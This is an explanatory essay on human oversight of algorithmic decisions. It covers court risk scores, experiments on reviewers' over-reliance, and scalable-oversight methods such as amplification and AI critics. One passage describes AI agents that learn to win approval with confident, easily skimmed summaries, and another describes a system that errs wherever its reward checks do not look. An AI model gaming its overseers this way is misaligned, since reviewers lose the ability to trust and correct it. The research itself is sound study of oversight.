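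The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court noted that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report, such as how many times he had been arrested. But this only verifies the inputs. A defendant who confirms that he has twelve arrests still does not know how much they raised his score, or whether they should have.

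The court did limit how judges use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how the program weighs different factors;
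- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- the program was meant for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that scores can be wrong, but not which ones are. The court relied on the judge's discretion to identify those. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with about 10% of scores because of circumstances the program could not take into account, and the court expected judges to use their discretion in a similar way. It cited no evidence that judges can tell which scores to disagree with. Like the European court's test in SCHUFA, its rule limits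 a score's influence without requiring that anyone be able to assess the score.

The trial judge had said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", which helped defeat the appeal. If he was right, the score neither harmed Loomis nor improved the decision. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the program worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

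### Why a judge cannot check a score

A judge has to decide before anyone knows whether the defendant will offend. Even afterwards, the judge can learn little about a score's accuracy from a single outcome. If a tool correctly puts a group's risk at 30%, seven in ten of its members will not offend, so a defendant who stays out of trouble does not show that his score was wrong. The judge would have to follow many defendants with similar scores to learn whether the scores are accurate.

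A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what he would have done if released. Suppose she releases 70 of 100 defendants and jails 30, and 14 of those she released commit new crimes. She knows about those 14, but the number she jailed needlessly could be anything from none to 30. She may read in the newspaper about a wrongful release, but not about a needless detention. She can therefore learn from experience to be stricter much more easily than she can learn to be more lenient.

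Researchers also lack these outcomes, a gap they call the selective labels problem. They cannot assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same scores, because the judge may have jailed them for reasons the score left out. One solution is to compare judges who receive similar cases more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 70% of low-scoring defendants and 14% of those released offend, a second releases 80% and 15% offend, and a third releases 90% and 16% offend. If the pattern continues, about 17% would offend under a judge who released everyone. This is an estimate for the whole group and cannot show what any particular jailed defendant would have done.

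Arrest and conviction records are also an imperfect measure of actual offending, because many crimes go unreported and the number of recorded offences depends partly on how much policing a neighbourhood gets. Failure to appear in court is easier to measure accurately.

### What judges do with the scores

Virginia's judges responded to the scores but often departed from them. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off for recommending an alternative to jail or prison with those just above it, who should have been alike in most other ways. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of all offenders recommended for an alternative received one.

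Stevenson and Doleac measured the tool's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after its introduction. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall overall, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version (2024) also found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

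These results are disappointing compared with earlier simulations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who estimated that following an algorithm's bail recommendations could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. But the simulation replaced judges' decisions with the algorithm's, whereas Virginia's judges kept their discretion and had aims besides preventing crime.

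One of those aims was leniency towards the young. Youth is among the best predictors of offending, so young people get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young offenders seem less culpable. Introducing the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In simulations where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. A judge who spared a 20-year-old with a high score may have believed the score but still thought prison was wrong for him.

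Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities statewide, but disparities did grow in the courts where it seemed to have the most influence. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, using bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there already saw risk scores. From June 2011 they also received recommendations, but only for defendants with scores below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Judges had the scores both before and after the change,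 so better information about defendants is unlikely to explain the increase.

Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge, presumably because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet sentences fell on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac similarly suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from political attack.

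If so, judges' decisions depend partly on who will take the blame, as the argument for holding the signer responsible would predict. But more pressure does not necessarily make judges more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that bail judges facing competitive elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed.

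### Whether their departures are accurate

Judges who often depart from a tool's recommendations add errors unless they choose those departures well. If the tool's recommendations are right for 75% of defendants, a judge must reject wrong recommendations at three or more times the rate she rejects right ones to avoid adding more errors than she corrects.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether the PSA improves bail decisions. Cases entered the trial over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). The judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit, and received the PSA's recommendation in only some cases, selected effectively at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early paper on the trial, reports that the judge always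 had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest as well. The defence lawyer sometimes added details about the person's job, family and time in the area.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the trial, which Kosuke Imai helped to run. Judges' decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly reduce errors. Following the PSA every time would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a new crime if released without it, so the judges were right to reject some of its harsher recommendations.

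*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that in another American city, most judges' departures from the algorithm's recommendations led to more misconduct. The law there let bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so they could not justify a departure by other aims. The study estimated how much misconduct would have followed if each judge had released the same share of defendants but let the algorithm choose them, so a judge would not look worse just for being more lenient than the algorithm.

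Overall, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than chance in choosing when to override it. By this measure, most of the judges had no evaluative capacity. The estimates depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved, but Angelova and colleagues obtained similar results with several other methods and definitions of misconduct.

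The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not identify them by counting overrides. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, whereas the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

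A judge cannot tell from her own cases whether she improves on the risk scores, because she never sees what the people she jails would have done if released. A court system with records from dozens of judges can estimate which ones do, and could then give those judges more discretion or teach the others what to look for. The skilled judges had served for about as long as the rest, so experience alone does not seem to be enough. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

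The studies of Dane County and the other city measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In Dane County, the PSA did worse than the judges largely because it recommended cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so their comparison excludes differences in strictness and measures only the ability to tell who is riskier. A judge could be right that a tool's cut-off is too harsh and still be bad at choosing which defendants to release. The two places also used different tools, and one may have had better judges.

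People without legal training have trouble with risk scores too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) in which members of the public predicted defendants' behaviour. Those who saw an algorithm's predictions were more accurate than those who did not, but significantly less accurate than the algorithm. The algorithm's advice also had different effects on their predictions for high-risk black and white defendants. In further experiments, Green and Chen found that participants could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been, and did not rely on it more when it performed better. The participants were not accountable for any real cases, so fear of blame cannot explain these difficulties.

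Human discretion can still improve decisions in other settings. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which hundreds of American social workers used an algorithm while deciding how to respond to reports of child maltreatment. Their oversight of the algorithm made decisions more efficient and more equitable. The social workers, like the best bail judges, may have had relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

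### The prediction and the decision to detain

A risk score is a prediction, but the decision to jail someone also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a judge thinks that jailing a person needlessly is *k* times as bad as releasing someone who then offends. If the risk of offending is *p*, the expected harm of release is *p*, and the expected harm of detention is *k*(1 − *p*). She should detain him only if

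*p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

A judge who thinks needless detention and mistaken release are equally bad should detain only people whose risk is above 50%. If she thinks needless detention is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and if she thinks it is a third as bad, the threshold is 25%. Two judges could therefore accept the same prediction of 40% and make opposite decisions without either misjudging the risk.

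The choice also affects whether a tool is worth following. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judges' own decisions in Dane County were clearly preferable to the PSA's if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a new crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better.

A judge who cannot vouch for a tool's 40% risk estimate can still take responsibility for deciding how much risk justifies jail. She can tell the defendant that she accepts the estimate and why she thinks it does or does not justify jail, and a higher court can review her reasons. Whoever built, tested or chose the tool is better placed to answer for the estimate.

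The judge needs to know what the score means. Virginia's score and COMPAS's bars rank people without giving a probability, so a judge who sees an eight out of ten cannot tell whether the risk is 20% or 60%. Even when a tool gives a probability, someone has to check that about 10% of the people it rates at 10% go on to offend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, few studies of these tools report the results of this check.

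A recommendation also contains a value judgement. Virginia's cut-off came from a target for diverting offenders, not from a decision about how much risk would justify prison. A judge who rejects the recommendation might think that the prediction is wrong for this defendant, or that the cut-off is wrong for everyone like him. Courts could ask judges to record which reason applies, then test the disagreements about risk against later outcomes, at least for the people released, and review the disagreements about values for consistency.

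Fairness between groups also involves a value judgement. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool labels 400 people in the first group and 200 in the second as high-risk, and 60% of those labelled in each group reoffend. The label is equally reliable in both groups, but the tool wrongly labels 160 of the 600 people in the first group who would not reoffend (27%), compared with 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot make both the label's reliability and the error rates equal across groups. Judges cannot resolve this one case at a time, so the authority that adopts the tool should decide which kind of equality matters more and defend its choice.

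A similar objection applies to leaving the detention threshold entirely to each judge. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that when a tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from it often gave more weight to criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. Even if each judge could explain her threshold, a defendant could reasonably object that his freedom depended on which judge he got. A legislature could set a common threshold openly and require judges to justify exceptions.

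## Whether explanations, training and warnings make the human check work

Organisations worried about reviewers missing errors usually try simple remedies first. They show reviewers the reasons for an output, have them decide before they see the output, train them, or warn them that it may be wrong. Any of these could raise the catch rate. But a remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious will also raise the false override rate, and one that only makes them more trusting will lower both rates.

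### Clinicians who could see the model's mistake

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI model in a 2023 *JAMA* experiment. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw explanations along with the AI's predictions, and the rest saw only the predictions.

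Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4%. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not prevent the harm. Yet the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction, but would still have had to make the diagnosis herself.

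Explanations may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the research, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding a map of the image areas that had influenced the AI raised this to 88.5%, but that gain could be due to chance.

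### An explanation that permits a check and one that only persuades

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer may help a developer looking for faults, but it often leaves the reviewer unable to tell whether this particular answer is right.

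Suppose an AI system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. A reader can confirm the answer in seconds. If the system instead answered Munich and highlighted a sentence about his family moving there, the reader could see just as quickly that the sentence did not support the answer.

Now suppose the system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the critic's praise for the special effects and the theme. The praise is real, but further down the critic complains about the characters and calls the film terrible. The reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, as she would have done without the AI. The highlighting looks the same as in the Einstein example, but here it makes a wrong answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

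The marks that colonoscopy software puts on the screen are like the Einstein example. A coloured patch over the pancreas on a REDMOD scan would be more like the film review, because the tissue under it would still look normal to the radiologist.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies, including tests on loan decisions, recidivism and trivia questions. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, people and AI together outperformed both in only three, and in those three they also did so without explanations. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the studies' results.

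Some answers cannot be verified from an explanation, however complete it is. A judge who knew exactly how each fact affected a defendant's risk score would still not know whether the defendant would reoffend.

### What a check costs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, with 731 people, on whether people check an AI's answers more when checking is easier. Participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

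Showing people the path made no clear difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, presumably because they took so much effort to follow. The 15 people who were shown a path that turned blue after crossing a wall never accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

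Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simple version of this idea, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *v* what a right answer is worth to the reviewer, and *t* the cost of a check that always finds and fixes an error. Checking is worth her while only if

*ev* > *t*.

With an error rate of 20% and a bonus of 50 cents, a check is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, a check would be worth up to half a cent. A reviewer of a very accurate system may therefore reasonably skip checks unless they take much less effort. A doctor may also check less than her patient would want, because she spends the time while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed error.

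These experiments show that an explanation can make people use an ability they already have. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, and the simulated AI's mistakes were always visible in this way. A medical system could give an explanation that looks correct for a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor might need years of training to find the flaw.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" methods, which are meant to make people think for themselves. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately.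 Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request the advice.

The table shows how often participants found the right ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate from the other two.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals with right advice | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

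Cognitive forcing more than tripled the rate at which people caught wrong advice, but they still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than they would have without any advice. It also seems to have made them reject more correct advice, which would explain why their overall accuracy hardly changed. On these estimates, forcing reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, forcing would prevent about one error per 100 meals and cause nearly five.

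The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a delay. Forcing seemed to help people who enjoy demanding mental work the most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to perform worst on wrong advice when using the designs they liked and trusted most. A company that chose its review software based on staff preference could easily choose the wrong one.

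Newer research suggests that the order matters for professionals too. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

Deciding first helps only if the reviewer's own judgement is somewhat informative. It would do little for a radiologist using REDMOD, whose first answer would usually be "normal" whether the warning was true or false.

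### Labels and warnings

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts treat the same mistake differently when they think an AI system made it. In the study, 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The fair mark was 8 for one version of the work, which had four of the five answers correct, and 2 for the other, which had only one correct. The teachers saw which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark with simple arithmetic.

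When teachers were shown a mark that was too harsh, their own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the harsh mark came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from AI. In the main statistical analysis, the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark shown was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Teachers rated the AI as less able and less fair than a colleague, but this did not protect students from its harsh marks.

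In the earlier chest X-ray experiment, labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. Together, the two results suggest that the label matters in some situations, but much less than whether the advice is wrong. Even the teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark left almost half of the error uncorrected. Each teacher marked only one invented exercise, with no student waiting for the grade, so some may have taken less care than usual.

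A warning can reduce people's deference to AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from the proportions of dark and light cells in tissue samples. Some students were told that the AI helping them was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and a third group was told nothing about its accuracy. The two statements mean the same thing, but emphasising the errors did more to stop students following wrong suggestions. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes later, when they worked without it.

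In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also made people less likely to adopt its mistakes. But in a third experiment, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone. People could do the task easily without the AI, so the best remedy would have been to remove it. Removing the AI is not such an easy remedy for a hospital when the software finds cancers that its radiologists miss.

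### Training

General AI training has a weak record. The physicians in Pakistan who were misled by flawed chatbot suggestions had all completed 20 hours of it, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A preprint by Puppart and Aru, listed in *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, found that a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. In the Greek experiment, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks teachers need to practise on the specific situations where their judgement is likely to fail.

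People's attitudes to AI may matter more than their knowledge. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, according to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*. An employer could try to recruit sceptics or train people to be sceptical, but this would improve decisions only if they did not also reject many more correct suggestions.

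### When people and AI together beat both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

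The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one research team's experiments, which used the same design for several tasks, people classified bird photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. For detecting fake hotel reviews, the corresponding figures were 55%, 73% and 69%.

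In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also judge better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, leaving the final decision to a person is safest on tasks where people need the AI least.

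The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and finds the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. However, fewer than a tenth of the comparisons included AI working alone.

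This time, explanations went with larger gains over people working alone. The explanations may have helped people to check the AI, or merely persuaded them to follow it more often, which also improves results when the AI is better than the person. More promisingly, combinations did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of the task. These findings are correlations, so something else about the experiments may explain them. A hospital could still try dividing the task by having REDMOD assess the tissue while the radiologist checks the patient's identity, history and earlier scans.

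### Designing the work around the reviewer

Most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. They rarely last long enough to show how months of reviewing affect people. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the attention and skill it requires. They discuss AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and repeatedly ask a user to approve the next one. Users who receive too many requests stop reading them closely.

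Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could make the agents worse. If developers train an agent to win approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals would become less reliable still as training data.

They want developers and employers to design for the reviewer's needs. Developers could let an agent take harmless steps without approval, group related actions for review, and pause it before consequential ones. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, plant known errors, and have reviewers regularly do the work without AI. They could also drop productivity targets that reward quick approval, and make sure nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving.

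Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records are not enough, because they still depend on an alert and skilled reader. Their case is strongest on fatigue, which no explanation can cure. The evidence that AI erodes skills is more mixed, as the Norwegian colonoscopy trial showed. Nobody has tested the whole set of measures together. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that tracking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree is workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measurements instead of checking.

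A reviewer who spots every error still has to correct them. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases, and its explanations expose every mistake. A reviewer who can solve 80% of the remaining cases herself would raise accuracy to 98%, but one who can solve only 20% would raise it to 92%. The weaker reviewer could still help by passing the cases she can't solve to a specialist, if there is one.

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to assign oversight to people with the expertise to evaluate the output. No hospital has anyone with the expertise to evaluate REDMOD's warnings, and rest, training or a better display would not make anyone able to do so.

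## Splitting the task and using AI critics to help a human judge

If no amount of training or rest would enable a reviewer to judge an output, an easier task may help. She may be able to judge the parts of a long answer, or one specific criticism of it, even if she can't judge the whole. Researchers on scalable oversight have pursued both ideas since 2018. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states the assumption behind both, that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed trip by ticking off the towns.

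### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, a way to train an AI system on questions too large for one person to answer. Suppose a hospital wants a system that can check whether a summary of a patient's 300-page record leaves out anything that matters for an operation. No doctor has time to read the whole record. The training would go roughly like this:

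1. At first the system's answers are random, so a doctor answers small questions alone, such as whether one page mentions an allergy. The system learns to imitate her answers.
2. The doctor takes a larger question, such as which drugs the patient has reacted badly to. She splits it into questions about single pages, copies of the system answer those, and she combines the answers.
3. The system learns to give the combined answer directly.
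4. With the improved system's help, the doctor takes on a still larger question, such as whether the summary omits a dangerous reaction, and the system learns from that answer too.

The method works only if the doctor and several copies of the system do better together in each round than the system does alone. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers.

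Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The system learned almost as quickly this way as it did when trained on correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the problems instead of a person, so the experiments do not show that people can split up real problems.

In the hospital example, suppose the doctor divides the record into 60 parts, and the system has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a drug reaction in each. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 45%. The doctor can catch a false report by opening the page it came from. But if the system overlooks the only mention of a real reaction, she has no reason to open that page.

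Some parts may be as hard to judge as the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that experts can disagree about the parts too, and that splitting helps only if the parts are easier to judge correctly than the original task. It also warns against treating related pieces of evidence as independent. If one doctor's mistaken note about an allergy was copied onto ten pages, ten matching answers based on those pages are no stronger evidence than one.

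Splitting would not help a radiologist judge REDMOD's warnings, because she could not see the texture in a small region of the scan either.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues start from reward modelling, in which people rate a system's work, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system is trained to earn high predicted ratings. In the recursive version, AI assistants trained this way help people rate the next system.

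To train a system that writes medical summaries, a hospital might first train one AI helper to find the page that supports each statement, and another to list diagnoses that the summary omits. Doctors can easily rate the first helper's work by comparing a statement with the cited page. They then use the helpers' reports to rate whole summaries, and the hospital uses these ratings to train the summary-writing system. That system could later help doctors rate something harder, such as a treatment plan.

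The helpers must cover everything that matters. If none of them checks dates, the system that writes the summaries could get dates wrong without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI system propose the list of checks and another look for gaps. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one round to the next. They also expect the human to do a smaller share of the evaluation each round, so after several rounds a doctor might mostly be judging reports about other reports.

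### Testing non-experts against experts

If nobody can judge an answer, it is hard to know whether any of these methods works. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, develop a test design, first proposed by Cotra, that avoids this problem. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the system without expert help until they are satisfied with the results, which experts then score.

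In one hypothetical example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model, and clinicians judge the advice afterwards. If non-experts could do this consistently across many tasks, that would be some reason to trust the same method on tasks where no experts exist.

Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was simpler. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, and the researchers scored their responses against known answers.

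| | Specialised exam questions | Questions about a long story, in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The participants did much of the evaluating themselves. Some asked about each possible answer in a new conversation to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. Others asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

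These results are encouraging but come from only four people per task. The researchers left out one person from each group who, without help, did much better than the others. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. They accepted some false claims that were stated confidently, and their combined vote was wrong on 19% of the exam questions where it showed the most confidence.

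### AI critics

An AI critic lists possible flaws in an answer, and a person decides which criticisms are right. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested an early version on summaries of stories and articles. People had deliberately written some of the summaries with a hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers who saw up to eight criticisms from a model found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers working alone.

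The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted reviewers'. But assisted reviewers made more criticisms in total, so they also made more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary compared with about 0.23. Because all of these summaries contained a flaw, the test gives a catch rate but no false override rate. The models also seemed to detect some flaws that their critiques did not mention, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

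*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes a more realistic test of this approach, using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise computer programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

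CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the edited versions were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer false criticisms, though still more than people made unaided. CriticGPT therefore found most of the bugs, and the contractors improved the critiques mainly by removing false criticisms.

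OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critic, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

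False criticisms do more harm when the human cannot recognise them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug, and a critic finds 40 of those but also reports a bug in 190 of the 950 sound programs. If a reviewer acted on every criticism, fixing the 40 faulty programs but breaking the 190 sound ones, the number of faulty programs would rise from 50 to 200. If she acted on all the true criticisms, she would have to reject about four-fifths of the false ones to keep the number at 50.

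A human judge can often check a criticism when it is specific. In one CriticGPT example, a program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's location began with those characters, and the critic pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer can confirm this by trying "/safedir2".

When a criticism is too hard to judge, a person could judge a criticism of that criticism. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this idea with people and AI systems, and its results support the claim that each step is easier than the one before. But each step also takes the person further from the original answer.

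### What newer critics find

Critics have improved since CriticGPT. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), AI reviewers searched scientific papers for errors that the researchers had inserted. The best single model, GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of them. Several models together found 83.3%, because the errors they caught only partly overlapped. Both rates are much higher than those of most of the doctors and students in the earlier experiments, though the task was different. However, combining critics produces a longer list of criticisms, which will usually include more false ones.

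A second AI critic may add less than a human would. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature*-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. An AI reviewer and a human overlapped about as little as two humans did. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI system would therefore preserve most of the variety in a journal's reviews, but a panel of only AI systems would have much less.

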